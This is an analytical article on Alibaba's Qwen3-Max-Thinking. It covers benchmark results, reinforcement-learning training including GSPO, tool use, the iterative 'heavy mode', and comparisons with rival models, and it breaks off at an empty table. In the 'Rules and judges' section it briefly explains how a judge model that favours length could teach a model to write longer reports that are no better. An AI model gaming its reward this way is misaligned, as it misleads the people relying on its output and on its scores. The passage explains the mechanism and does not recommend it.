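Independent testers also found scores close to full marks. GPT-5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AIME 2025 Benchmark* with 99.0 per cent. When Vals AI last updated its AIME table in April 2026, 27 of the 96 entries were above 90 per cent, and the company had stopped running the test on new models. Artificial Analysis tested the final Qwen3-Max-Thinking with version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index, which no longer includes AIME 2025, so its January analysis gives no AIME score for that model. *Artificial Analysis Revamps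 Intelligence Index* names contamination as one possible reason that leading models scored so high. One of the replacement tests was CritPt, a set of 71 unpublished research-level physics problems. GPT-5.2, the best model at the time, scored 11.6 per cent on it.

Harder mathematics tests had already revealed limits that AIME and HMMT could not. Balunovic and colleagues gave six models a code interpreter and 20 recent problems from Project Euler, a website whose mathematical puzzles are meant to require programming. Unlike AIME problems, these are designed to stay hard for people who can write code. GPT-5 did best with 55 per cent, although it had scored 95.0 on AIME 25 without tools.

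Proofs were harder still. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where human graders check every step, GPT-5 earned 16 of 42 points, three short of a bronze medal, even though the model made 32 attempts at each problem and MathArena graded only the proof it picked. MathArena did not include Qwen3-Max-Thinking in this test, and Alibaba published no proof scores for it. In Alibaba's January table, the final version scored 83.9 on IMOAnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level questions with short answers.

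By 2026, the best models were also scoring close to full marks on olympiad proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a 2026 paper on MathArena's newer tests, reports 98 per cent for GPT-5.5 on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad and 74 per cent on research-level questions. By then MathArena had added proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and ArXivMath, a monthly series of problem sets drawn from new research papers. Using new papers reduces the risk that a model has already seen the answers, but the problems don't stay difficult for long. LLM Reference lists 91.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5 on the June 2026 set of 49 problems.

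## What did further training change between the thinking preview and the final version?

The final version did much better than the thinking preview on expert questions, detailed instructions and office tasks, and it could search the web or run code without being told when to. Artificial Analysis, apparently the only outside tester to publish overall scores for both, gave the preview 32 points and the final version 40. But the final version wrote almost three times as much text on the same tests, and no published result shows how much of the gain came from better reasoning rather than longer reasoning.

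### The training that Alibaba described

In its January announcement, Alibaba Cloud credited the improvement to more parameters and a large amount of computation for reinforcement learning. The mention of parameters is confusing, because its accompanying news post gave the same size as in September, over a trillion. 36Kr also reported the same amount of pretraining data, 36 trillion tokens, followed by a larger round of reinforcement learning. The two versions therefore probably started from the same pretrained model, though Alibaba did not confirm this.

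More reinforcement learning means more rounds of attempting problems and scoring the answers. For example, the model might write eight solutions to a mathematics problem, three of which reach the right answer. Training then makes the model more likely to reason as it did in those three and less likely to reason as it did in the other five. Over many thousands of problems, habits such as checking a result become more common if they lead to right answers.

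Alibaba taught the model to use tools in two stages. The first was fine-tuning, which usually means training a model to imitate worked examples. One example might contain a question about today's weather, a correctly written search request, the search result and an answer based on it. This teaches a model how to call a tool, but not necessarily when. It might still search the web for 12 × 12, or answer a question about today's share prices from memory.

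In the second stage, Alibaba trained the model on varied tasks and scored the results. If searching improves answers to questions about recent events, this kind of training makes the model more likely to search when it gets such questions. Alibaba did not say whether it also penalised unnecessary tool calls, which would affect speed and cost.

36Kr tried the resulting model on two tasks that need more than one tool. The first was to find *The Old Drunkard's Pavilion*, a classical Chinese essay, and replace every 也, a particle that ends many of its sentences, with the character for "meow". The model searched for the text, then used code to make the replacement. The second was to explain which shares had been affected by a jump in memory-chip prices and draw their price charts. The model collected information online, analysed it with the code interpreter and produced a full report in under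 a minute. These are single demonstrations, so they show that the model could combine tools but not how reliably.

The memory tool in Qwen Chat lets the model look up what a user has told it before. If a user has mentioned being vegetarian, for example, the model can check that before it suggests dinner. Alibaba said that search and memory reduced hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), but it published no measurements of this.

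Alibaba published scores both with and without tools for one benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, on which the final version scored 30.2 without tools and 49.8 with them. Some of that gain may come from finding facts needed to answer the questions, and some from finding pages that discuss the questions themselves.

### Rules and judges

Alibaba used both rule-based and model-based feedback in the second stage. A rule-based score comes from a fixed procedure. For the "meow" task, a program could make the replacement in the original essay and compare the result with the model's output character by character. The model would get 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else.

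Such a program can't grade the report on memory-chip shares, because it could check that the charts exist and the prices are correct, but not whether the explanation makes sense. In model-based feedback, a second model reads the report, perhaps with a list of criteria, and gives it a score such as 0.7.

Rules are consistent and take little compute, but they cover only tasks with a checkable result. Using a model as the judge extends training to almost any task, but also passes on the judge's errors. If the judge tends to give longer reports higher scores, the model learns to write longer reports, whether or not they are better. Alibaba did not say which tasks used which kind of feedback, or which model did the judging.

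### GSPO, a possible ingredient

Alibaba also did not name the algorithm that used these scores to update the model. Qwen's launch post, which TestingCatalog (2026) quoted, mentions only "advanced RL". A plausible candidate is Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which the Qwen team published in July 2025, about six weeks before the first Qwen3-Max release.

GSPO begins with a group of answers to the same question. Each answer i gets a score rᵢ between 0 and 1, and the algorithm compares that score with the rest of the group:

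Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The result, called the advantage, is positive for answers that did better than average. If only one of four answers is right, its advantage is about 1.73 and each wrong answer's is about −0.58. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

Generating answers is slow, so developers collect a large batch of them and then update the model several times from that batch. After the first update, the model differs slightly from the one that wrote the answers. The algorithm therefore calculates how much more or less likely each answer has become under the current model.

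GRPO, an earlier and widely used method, makes this correction separately for each token. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that this misuses importance sampling, a statistical technique that reweights samples from an old distribution to make estimates about a new one. The estimate is good when it averages over many samples, but GRPO has only one sample at each position in an answer, so its corrections are mostly noise. The noise builds up over long answers and can make training collapse. In the team's experience, a collapsed run often could not recover, even from an earlier checkpoint with different settings.

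GSPO calculates one ratio for the whole answer:

sᵢ = (P_new(answer i) / P_old(answer i))^(1 / number of tokens)

Suppose an answer has three tokens, and the current model is 1.5, 0.8 and 0.9 times as likely as the old one to write them. GRPO weights each token by its own ratio. GSPO multiplies the three ratios to get 1.08 and takes the cube root, so every token gets a weight of about 1.026.

The algorithm then maximises this quantity, averaged over the group:

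min(sᵢAᵢ, clip(sᵢ)Aᵢ)

Here "clip" keeps the ratio between two limits, 0.9997 and 1.0004 in the team's experiments. Once a good answer's ratio passes the upper limit, or a bad answer's falls below the lower one, that answer stops influencing the update. This prevents the model from moving too far based on old samples. Such narrow limits suit long answers, where the average change per token is tiny.

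GSPO is especially relevant to mixture-of-experts models. In a 48-layer Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, Zheng and colleagues found that about 10 per cent of the experts used for the same answer changed after each update. The probability of a single token could then jump, while the probability of the whole answer remained fairly steady. With GSPO, the team no longer needed to record which experts the old model used and force the current one to reuse them, as it had with GRPO. That step had taken extra memory and communication between chips.

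In experiments starting from the same 30-billion-parameter model, GSPO scored higher than GRPO on AIME 2024 and two programming tests for the same amount of training computation, even though it discarded about a hundred times as many tokens through clipping.

Later work questions the explanation but not the result. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes a version of GSPO without the sequence-level weights. On a Qwen3 model of the same size, this version's learning curve was almost the same as that of GSPO with the weights, which suggests that most of GSPO's benefit comes from the clipping.

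GSPO has another limitation that matters for tool use. *HISPO* (2026) points out that GSPO treats a whole chain of reasoning as a single unit, so if the model makes a useless search and then solves the problem with a good program, both steps get the same credit. However, Zheng and colleagues proposed a variant that can give different tokens different advantages, partly for training over several turns.

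In July 2025, Zheng and colleagues said they had already used GSPO for "the latest Qwen3 models", and it was meant for models like Qwen3-Max, a trillion-parameter mixture of experts. However, neither the September nor the January announcement of Qwen3-Max mentions it. Even if Alibaba used GSPO, it probably used it for the thinking preview as well, so the algorithm alone would not explain why the final version was better.

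### Two modes in one snapshot

The January snapshot combined thinking and non-thinking modes, so a developer could ask the same model for a quick translation and then turn on thinking for a difficult proof. The September release could not do this, but qwen3-max-preview already offered both modes under one name. Alibaba did not say whether that name referred to one set of weights or two. It also did not say whether it merged the modes in January by the same method it used for the first Qwen3 models.

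Alibaba Cloud said in its update log that merging the modes had significantly improved overall performance. It gave no figures and used almost the same sentence for qwen3-vl-flash, a small vision model released the same week, so the statement is weak evidence that the merger itself improved Qwen3-Max. In the same entry, the company also linked the built-in tools to higher accuracy on complex problems, but those tools worked only in thinking mode.

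### Alibaba's missing comparison

Alibaba does not seem to have published a direct comparison of the thinking preview and the final version. The log entry compares the final version with the snapshot of 23 September, which is the non-thinking release, and does not mention the thinking preview. The table in the January announcement has columns for four other companies' models but none for any earlier Qwen3-Max.

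Alibaba sometimes publishes such figures. When it introduced Qwen3.6-Max-Preview later in 2026, Alibaba Cloud listed the model's gains over Qwen3.6-Plus test by test, including 6.3 points on SciCode and 2.3 on SuperGPQA.

Alibaba's scores do allow a rough comparison with the non-thinking versions.

| Test | Earlier non-thinking version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.6 (September release) | 75.3 |
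| Tau2-Bench | 74.8 (September release) | 82.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 57.5 (Qwen3-Max-Preview) | 85.9 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 86.1 (Qwen3-Max-Preview) | 90.2 |

The largest gain is on LiveCodeBench, where thinking also greatly helped Alibaba's smaller model. These figures combine the effects of turning thinking on and four months of further training, and the test conditions may also have changed. Separating the two effects requires scores for the thinking preview.

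### What Artificial Analysis measured

Artificial Analysis tested both thinking versions and published its comparison on 29 January 2026. The table below adds the September release. The detailed scores for the thinking preview come from LLMBase's *Model Comparison*, and two of those for the final version come from LLMBase's *Qwen3 Max Thinking*. Both pages copy Artificial Analysis' data. The token count for the September release comes from Artificial Analysis' page on that model.

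| Measure | September release, non-thinking | Thinking preview | Final version, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 31 | 32 | 40 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.1% | 12.0% | 26.2% |
| IFBench | 44.1% | 53.8% | 71% |
| GPQA Diamond | 76.4% | 77.6% | 86.1% |
| GDPval-AA rating | – | 958 | 1170 |
| Output tokens for the index | 13 million | 30 million | 86 million |

The Intelligence Index combines ten tests. LLMBase lists scores of 32.5 for the thinking preview and 39.7 for the final version, a gain of 7.2 points, slightly less than the eight suggested by the rounded figures. These scores can be compared only with others from the version of the index used in January 2026. Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt the index with harder tests, and *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de Qwen3 Max Thinking* now lists the final version at an estimated 21 points.

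Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, written and checked by experts in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. The model improved from 12 to 26 per cent, but still got almost three-quarters of the answers wrong. On a test this long, chance alone would usually move a score by only about one point, so the improvement is real.

IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions about the form of its answer, such as a limit on how often a certain word appears. According to Artificial Analysis' *𝜏²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* page, it has 58 kinds of constraint, chosen to differ from those that models usually train on. A program checks whether the answer meets them. This check closely resembles rule-based feedback, so Alibaba's training may have helped directly with this test. The 17-point gain is still useful to people who need answers in an exact format.

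GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The final version answered about 17 more of them correctly than the thinking preview did.

GDPval-AA is closest to office work. VentureBeat described it as a set of tasks from 44 occupations in which the model has to produce documents, slides, spreadsheets and other files. A judge sees two models' results for the same task without knowing which model made which, and picks the better one. Artificial Analysis turns these choices into Elo ratings, which convert to expected win rates in the same way as LMArena's scores:

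1 / (1 + 10^(−(1170 − 958)/400)) ≈ 0.77

Based on the two ratings, the final version should win about 77 per cent of comparisons with the thinking preview. This is an estimate, not a count of direct matches. Artificial Analysis froze each rating when it tested the model, so the two come from different dates.

Artificial Analysis gave both versions the same command line and web browser for these tasks through its own software, Stirrup, so Alibaba's built-in tools do not explain the higher rating. The further training seems to have made the model better at using tools it was given, as well as at choosing among Alibaba's own.

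### Where the improvement is uncertain

Artificial Analysis reported no test on which the final version scored below the thinking preview. But its announcement gives before-and-after scores for only three of the ten tests, and LLMBase's pages add a fourth, GPQA Diamond, so changes on the other six are harder to judge.

Two of these are programming tests. LLMBase lists a coding index of 24.5 for the thinking preview and 30.5 for the final version. The index appears to be one-third SciCode and two-thirds Terminal-Bench Hard, which tests command-line tasks. Those weights give the published index for both the thinking preview and a later model, Qwen3.7 Max.

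The final version almost certainly improved on the thinking preview at command-line tasks. The preview scored 38.7 on SciCode and 17.4 on Terminal-Bench Hard. If only the Terminal-Bench Hard score had changed, it would have had to rise to about 26.4 to match the final version's coding index. If only the SciCode score had changed, it would have had to rise to 56.7, well above the 48.8 that the much newer Qwen3.7 Max scored on SciCode.

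The only evidence on long documents comes from two different testers. Artificial Analysis measured 57.7 for the thinking preview on its long-context test, AA-LCR, and Alibaba reported 68.7 for the final version. Alibaba's scores were close to Artificial Analysis's on IFBench and GPQA Diamond but four points higher on Humanity's Last Exam, so at least some of the 11-point gap likely reflects a real improvement.

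Performance on customer-service tasks may not have changed. The thinking preview scored 83.6 on the telephone-company part of Tau2-Bench, while Alibaba reported 82.1 for the final version on Tau2-Bench as a whole. The two scores probably cover different tasks. CritPt, the test of research-level physics, does not seem to have scores for both versions.

The final version was still weak on factual knowledge. It scored −34 on AA-Omniscience, which rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and lets the model decline to answer. A negative score means that wrong answers outnumbered right ones. Artificial Analysis gave no score for the thinking preview in its comparison, so the effect of further training is unknown. Models take this test without tools, so the score does not contradict Alibaba's claim that search reduces false statements.

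The clearest reports of a decline come from a different tester, Vals AI, which used a different baseline. *Qwen 3 Max Thinking* (2026) compares the final version with "Qwen 3 Max", apparently the non-thinking September release. The final version did worse on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, placing 20th and 25th respectively. It did better on finance, placing second on a corporate finance test and improving by 10 per cent on a financial research test.

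Vals AI attributed the difference to the new reasoning mode. That is plausible, since the thinking preview also scored lower than the September release on Terminal-Bench Hard, and thinking had slightly lowered the smaller Qwen model's score on the same test. But it conflicts with Alibaba's report that the SWE-bench Verified score rose from 69.6 to 75.3. Differences in the software around the model may explain the conflict. Vals AI also limited output to 32,000 tokens, which may have cut some attempts short if the limit included reasoning.

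Providers often charge less for text they have recently processed, and programming agents resend the same long history at every step. Vals AI also found that the final version benefited less from this discount than its predecessor did, which made long tasks more expensive.

### Almost three times as much text

The final version wrote 86 million tokens for the Intelligence Index, 79 million of which were reasoning. At the lowest Singapore price, this output would cost about $516, compared with $180 for the thinking preview's output.

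Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* shows why the amounts could differ so much. The company lets each reasoning model write as many tokens as its developer allows. This is a fair test of what customers can get from a model, but it cannot show which model reasons better with the same amount of text.

Training can lengthen a model's reasoning. Zheng and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as the way language models develop deeper and longer reasoning. If a model gets more problems right when it tries a second method or checks its work, training rewards the longer answers, even if nobody tells the model to write more. The team also said that performance under GSPO kept improving as they increased the training computation and let the model generate longer answers.

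A developer can also make answers longer without new training, by raising the limit on reasoning or changing the default setting. Alibaba did not say whether it did this between November and January. If it did, the thinking preview might have achieved some of the improvement with different settings.

The thinking preview used 2.3 times as many tokens as the September release but scored only one point higher on the index. The final version used 2.9 times as many tokens as the thinking preview and scored about seven points higher. If the amount of text were all that mattered, the first increase should have raised the score much more than it did.

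The thinking preview was also an unusually weak starting point. It scored 53.5 on LiveCodeBench and 82.4 on MMLU-Pro, while the September release without thinking scored 76.7 and 84.1. Some of the later jump may therefore have come from fixing an unfinished model. The final version still shows large gains over the September release on Humanity's Last Exam, IFBench and GPQA Diamond.

More text does not guarantee a higher score for other companies' models either. Artificial Analysis found that GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Z.ai, used 167 million tokens to score 42. Longer reasoning may still have contributed a lot to Qwen3-Max's improvement, but the evidence suggests that the further training taught the model to make better use of the extra tokens.

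### A test with equal token budgets

A better test would give both versions the same questions and the same limits on reasoning, for example 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. *Primers • Qwen3* describes a "thinking budget" in the Qwen3 models that sets such a limit. When a version reached the limit, the tester would have to make it answer immediately, because counting unfinished attempts as wrong would unfairly penalise the version that usually thinks longer.

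The tester would then compare accuracy at each limit. If the two versions scored the same with the same number of tokens, longer reasoning would explain the gain. If the final version was ahead even at 2,000 tokens, training must have improved what it did with each token. If the versions were level at 2,000 tokens but the thinking preview stopped improving and was far behind at 32,000, the main change would be that the final version had learned to use long reasoning productively.

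A token limit alone would not make the comparison equal, because the thinking preview often stopped early. The tester would also need to record how many tokens each version used. Alternatively, the tester could run the preview three times on each question and combine the answers, which would use about 90 million tokens on the index. A majority vote would be a poor way to combine them on Humanity's Last Exam, where the preview was usually wrong.

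Neither Alibaba nor an outside tester seems to have published a comparison showing what further training changed between the thinking preview and the final version. Qwen3-max-preview appears to have been retired, so only Alibaba could still run one.

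## How much did extra computation at answer time add to the final version?

Without changing the model, heavy mode raised the final version's scores by 5 to 9 points on the five tests for which Alibaba published results. About three-fifths of the gain came from ordinary parallel sampling. The rest came from running the attempts in rounds, a method Alibaba introduced with the January release.

### How the January heavy mode worked

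Alibaba had already used the word "Heavy" in September for the set-up behind the full marks on AIME 25 and HMMT 25. In January, Alibaba Cloud described a different design, in a single paragraph. It argued that adding more parallel attempts often produces redundant reasoning, so it limited their number and spent the saved computation on further rounds:

1. The model makes a limited number of attempts at the question in parallel.
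2. A step called "take-experience" distils the main findings into notes.
3. The model starts a new round with the question and the notes. It can rely on what it has already worked out and concentrate on what is still uncertain.
4. The cycle repeats, and the model then gives its answer.

Alibaba did not disclose the number of attempts, rounds or tokens. It also did not say how the system reaches a final answer, or whether later rounds consist of one attempt or several.

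### One problem, two methods

The AIME problem about cubes shows how the two methods can differ. In the first case, exactly one of the three numbers is a multiple of 3. Once that number and one other are chosen, only one value of the last number works, which gives 354,294 triples. In the second case, all three are multiples of 3, which leaves a smaller problem where the numbers go up to 243 and the sum of their cubes must be a multiple of 81.

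The smaller problem is easy to miscount because, when exactly one of its numbers is a multiple of 3, nine values of the last number complete each triple, rather than one as in the larger problem. A model that still assumes one value counts 216,513 triples instead of 531,441, and its final answer is 807 instead of 735.

Suppose a model makes eight parallel attempts and five fall into the trap. All eight work out the same facts about remainders and count the same 354,294 triples, and a majority vote then returns the wrong answer, 807. More attempts would repeat the same work and probably the same mistake.

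In heavy mode, the model might make only four attempts at first, two of which give each answer. The notes could then read:

- Agreed: the first case gives 354,294 triples.
- Disputed: the smaller problem gives 216,513 or 531,441, depending on whether one or nine values complete a triple.
- Next: test this on a single pair of numbers.

In the second round, the model can go straight to the disputed step. If the first two numbers are 1 and 3, the last can be 17, 44, 71 and so on up to 233, which makes nine values. The answer is therefore 735.

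But if all four attempts had fallen into the trap, the notes would have listed the wrong count as agreed, and the next round might have built on it. Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, studied this risk in a similar method developed at Meta. When they passed on only incorrect solutions from one round to the next, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell sharply. The drop was larger for OpenAI's o3-mini than for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which suggests that Gemini was better at catching errors in what it was given.

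### Why short notes work better than full transcripts

A model could instead read the full transcripts of its earlier attempts, but these quickly fill the context window. A new attempt can take up to 114,688 of Qwen3-Max's 262,144 tokens. The remaining 147,456 can hold one earlier chain of reasoning at its maximum length, but not two. The same space could hold 1,000-token notes on the findings of more than 100 attempts.

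Alibaba had met this problem before with Tongyi DeepResearch, its 2025 model for web research. That model also had a heavy mode, in which several agents worked in parallel and another model combined their reports. According to the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), the full records of just two or three agents could exceed the context limit, so each agent passed on a compressed report. Tongyi DeepResearch scored 32.9 on Humanity's Last Exam in standard mode and 38.3 in heavy mode. Unlike the January design, its heavy mode combined the reports once and did not start new rounds.

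Long transcripts can also make answers worse. In *PaCoRe*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a system from the Chinese company StepFun that passes only the conclusion of each attempt to the next round. When they passed on the full reasoning instead, accuracy on HMMT 25 fell as they added computation.

### What each stage added

Alibaba Cloud's announcement gives the standard scores in a table and the heavy-mode results in a separate paragraph. Together, they show three stages for the same model.

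| Test | Standard score | Parallel sampling | New method | Gain from sampling | Further gain from new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 87.4 | 90.3 | 92.8 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 30.2 | 34.1 | 36.5 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 85.9 | 88.0 | 91.4 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 83.9 | 89.5 | 91.5 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 49.8 | 55.8 | 58.3 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
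| Average | 67.4 | 71.5 | 74.1 | 4.1 | 2.6 |

Parallel sampling used more tokens than a single answer, though Alibaba did not say how many more. The new method used about as many tokens as parallel sampling, so only the last column estimates how much working in rounds added.

LiveCodeBench was the only benchmark where the new method added more than sampling. One likely reason is that two correct programs rarely have the same text, so a simple vote between programs doesn't work. A model that compares several programs can still find the mistake in one of them.

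On GPQA, the further gain is about five of the 198 questions in the Diamond set, too few to prove much on their own. All five benchmarks with heavy-mode results show a gain, which would happen by chance about once in 32 times if the methods were equally good and the tests independent. But two of the five use the same exam, and Alibaba reported heavy-mode results for only these five of the 19 benchmarks in its main table.

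Some press reports gave the GPQA figures without explaining the baseline. VentureBeat wrote that scores "improved from 90.3 to 92.8" and called the improvements massive. Tech Newsday's *Alibaba unveils new contender in AI language model* (2026) said the score had improved by the same amount. The 90.3 figure is the January model's score with parallel sampling; the same model scored 87.4 in standard mode. Readers could easily mistake 90.3 for an earlier version's score or for the January model's standard-mode score.

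Further training apparently helped more than heavy mode on the two tests that allow a comparison. Artificial Analysis found gains of 14 points on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 8.5 on GPQA Diamond between the thinking preview and the final version. Heavy mode added 6.3 and 5.4 points to Alibaba's own scores on these tests. The gains from training also came with much longer reasoning, which takes more computation at answer time.

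Humanity's Last Exam without tools remained the hardest of the five tests, and heavy mode still got almost two-thirds of the questions wrong. Many of them depend on specialist facts, which a model may not find by thinking again. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that parallel sampling did not consistently make most models more accurate on factual questions. It reduced false answers, but mainly because the models more often declined to answer. With search, the model can look for the missing fact on each new attempt, which may be why heavy mode added 8.5 points with tools.

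### The claim to surpass Gemini 3 Pro

Alibaba Cloud said its test-time scaling let Qwen3-Max-Thinking surpass Google's Gemini 3 Pro on "key reasoning benchmarks". The scores support this on four of the five tests.

| Test | Qwen3-Max-Thinking, heavy mode | Gemini 3 Pro, standard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 92.8 | 91.9 | +0.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 36.5 | 37.5 | −1.0 |
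| LiveCodeBench v6 | 91.4 | 90.7 | +0.7 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 91.5 | 83.3 | +8.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 58.3 | 45.8 | +12.5 |

Two of the four leads are less than a point, and the 0.9-point lead on GPQA is about two questions. Without heavy mode, Qwen3-Max-Thinking was ahead only on IMO-AnswerBench, by 0.6 points, and on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, by 4.0. Parallel sampling widened these two leads but did not add another.

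Alibaba's figures for Gemini match those in Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, which gives 91.9 for GPQA Diamond and 37.5 for Humanity's Last Exam. These are standard scores, but Google also had a mode that used more computation, called Deep Think. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, described it as exploring several hypotheses in parallel and reported 41.0 on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. Neowin gave its GPQA Diamond score as 93.8. Deep Think was ahead of Qwen's heavy mode on both tests and came out almost eight weeks earlier.

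Qwen's result with tools compared more favorably. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* lists 53.4 for the February 2026 version of Deep Think with search and code, about five points below Qwen's heavy mode. But Google tested on the full exam, which includes questions with images. Qwen3-Max accepts only text, so Alibaba presumably left those questions out.

### Evidence from other systems

Other researchers have tested similar methods and published the kind of detail that Alibaba left out. Most agree that adding more attempts to a single vote stops helping fairly soon. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) explains that once a model has solved the easier problems, solving each additional one often takes exponentially more parallel attempts.

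Hu and colleagues' PaCoRe is the published method most similar to Alibaba's. In its largest setting, an 8-billion-parameter model makes 32 attempts at a problem, reads their conclusions, makes four more attempts and then writes one answer. The table compares PaCoRe with majority voting and gives the tokens used per problem in brackets.

| Method | HMMT 25 | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 75.4 (48,000) | 64.6 (56,000) |
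| Vote over 16 attempts | 85.9 (773,000) | 72.1 (904,000) |
| Vote over 256 attempts | 84.7 (12.4 million) | 73.0 (14.5 million) |
| PaCoRe, 16 attempts, then 1 | 92.9 (869,000) | 77.3 (1.1 million) |
| PaCoRe, 32 attempts, then 4, then 1 | 94.5 (1.8 million) | 78.4 (2.3 million) |

With 16 attempts, PaCoRe used slightly more tokens than voting and scored 5 to 7 points higher. But the comparison favours PaCoRe, because StepFun had trained its model specifically to combine attempts, while the votes came from the model before that training. On LiveCodeBench, that earlier model gained little from reading its own attempts. Alibaba did not say whether it trained Qwen3-Max-Thinking to use its notes.

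Systems without such training can also benefit. Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, had models repeatedly combine small groups of their own solutions into new ones. With 16 solutions in groups of four, this raised Gemini 3 Flash from 37.8 to 59.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual puzzles. On a small Qwen3 model, the method also beat purely parallel sampling and repeated revision of a single answer. Another Chinese model has a heavy mode in which a summary model reads the parallel attempts. This mode's lead over voting grew with the amount of computation, according to the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026).

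The result can depend on how tokens are counted. On AIME 2024, Madaan and colleagues raised o3-mini's score from 76.9 with one long chain of reasoning to 86.7 with parallel drafts and summaries. They matched the two methods only on the tokens leading to the final answer, which roughly determine the waiting time, and didn't count the discarded drafts. When they counted every token for Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeatedly revising one answer was the more efficient method.

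In *ODSA*, Meng and Zhang (2026) roughly matched the full cost of every method in the table, except the single attempt, for each model and test. In their system, one copy of a model directs others, which make new attempts, compare earlier ones or try to refute a proposed answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, the system also condenses each attempt into a short list of steps so that the reasoning doesn't overflow the context window.

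| Test and model | One attempt | Majority vote | Repeated self-revision | One-step combination | ODSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemma 4 31B | 42.7 | 44.7 | 54.0 | 60.7 | 60.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-OSS-120B | 45.3 | 49.3 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 50.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.0 | 65.3 | 64.0 | 69.3 | 75.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6, Gemma 4 31B | 81.3 | – | 90.0 | 90.0 | 95.3 |
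| LiveCodeBench v6, GPT-OSS-120B | 86.7 | – | 73.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.7 | – | 95.3 | 98.7 | 99.3 |

One-step combination, where the model reads several attempts and writes a new answer, is probably closest to what Alibaba called "parallel sampling and aggregation". ODSA beat one-step combination by an average of 1.5 points, compared with the 2.6 points Alibaba reported for its own method. Each test had only 50 questions, so neither figure is precise.

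The table also shows how much the choice of baseline matters, and Alibaba did not name its own. For Gemma on Humanity's Last Exam, combining the attempts in one step scored 16 points higher than a majority vote at about the same cost. If Alibaba compared its method with a simple vote on the short-answer tests, a better way of combining the attempts might have matched the method's scores without any new rounds.

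Two other papers cast more doubt on self-revision. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared seven methods with majority voting on mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and the same number of tokens for each method. No method was reliably better than voting in any of 36 comparisons, and all 18 comparisons involving self-inspection favoured voting. These models are much smaller than Qwen3-Max, and the revision methods reworked one answer instead of drawing on several.

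*Recursive Agentic Reasoning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models. Voting over five attempts added 6.0 points on average and up to three rounds of revision added 2.2, though the paper did not match the two methods' total computation. Much of voting's advantage came from replacing attempts that had run out of tokens before giving an answer. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-plus never ran out, and on Humanity's Last Exam it gained 3.0 points from revision and 0.7 from voting. It scored higher with voting than with revision on two of its other three tests, and the same with both on the third.

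This research makes Alibaba's gain of 2 to 3 points believable. The evidence is much stronger for combining several attempts than for asking a model to keep revising one answer.

### Who could use heavy mode

API customers almost certainly could not turn on heavy mode. The code example for the January snapshot sets only enable_thinking, which was still an on/off switch in Alibaba Cloud's February 2026 documentation, with no way to choose the number of attempts or rounds. Artificial Analysis' score of 86.1 on GPQA Diamond is also much closer to the standard mode's 87.4 than to heavy mode's 92.8.

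It is less clear whether heavy mode was available in Qwen Chat. The announcement said that adaptive tool use was available there but did not say the same of heavy mode. Alibaba Cloud's news post said only that the model was live in Qwen Chat and on Model Studio. VentureBeat described heavy mode as the core innovation driving the model, which could suggest to readers that every answer used it. Google, by contrast, offered Deep Think to AI Ultra subscribers.

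A developer could build a similar system from ordinary API calls. If each attempt used 30,000 output tokens, two rounds of four attempts and a final answer would cost about $1.62 at the lowest Singapore rate, compared with 18 cents for one attempt. Writing the notes would add slightly to the cost. The result might not match Alibaba's scores, because the company did not publish its instructions for the take-experience step, and such choices can affect scores a lot. Madaan and colleagues found that o3-mini scored 83.5 on AIME 2025 when it summarised all its drafts between rounds, but 72.1 when it received two randomly chosen drafts.

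## How did the final version compare with its rivals, and what replaced it?

At the January 2026 launch, Alibaba described Qwen3-Max-Thinking as comparable to the leading American models on 19 benchmarks. Alibaba's own scores support this claim on average, but the model was well behind Claude Opus 4.5 at using tools. In the same week, Artificial Analysis ranked it below three other Chinese models. By November, Alibaba had released three newer flagships.

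### Alibaba's 19 benchmarks

Alibaba Cloud compared the model with OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Thinking, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. The table gives Qwen's standard scores, without heavy mode. The last column shows the difference between Qwen's score and the best score among the four rivals.

| Test | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 | Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Gap to best rival |
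|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
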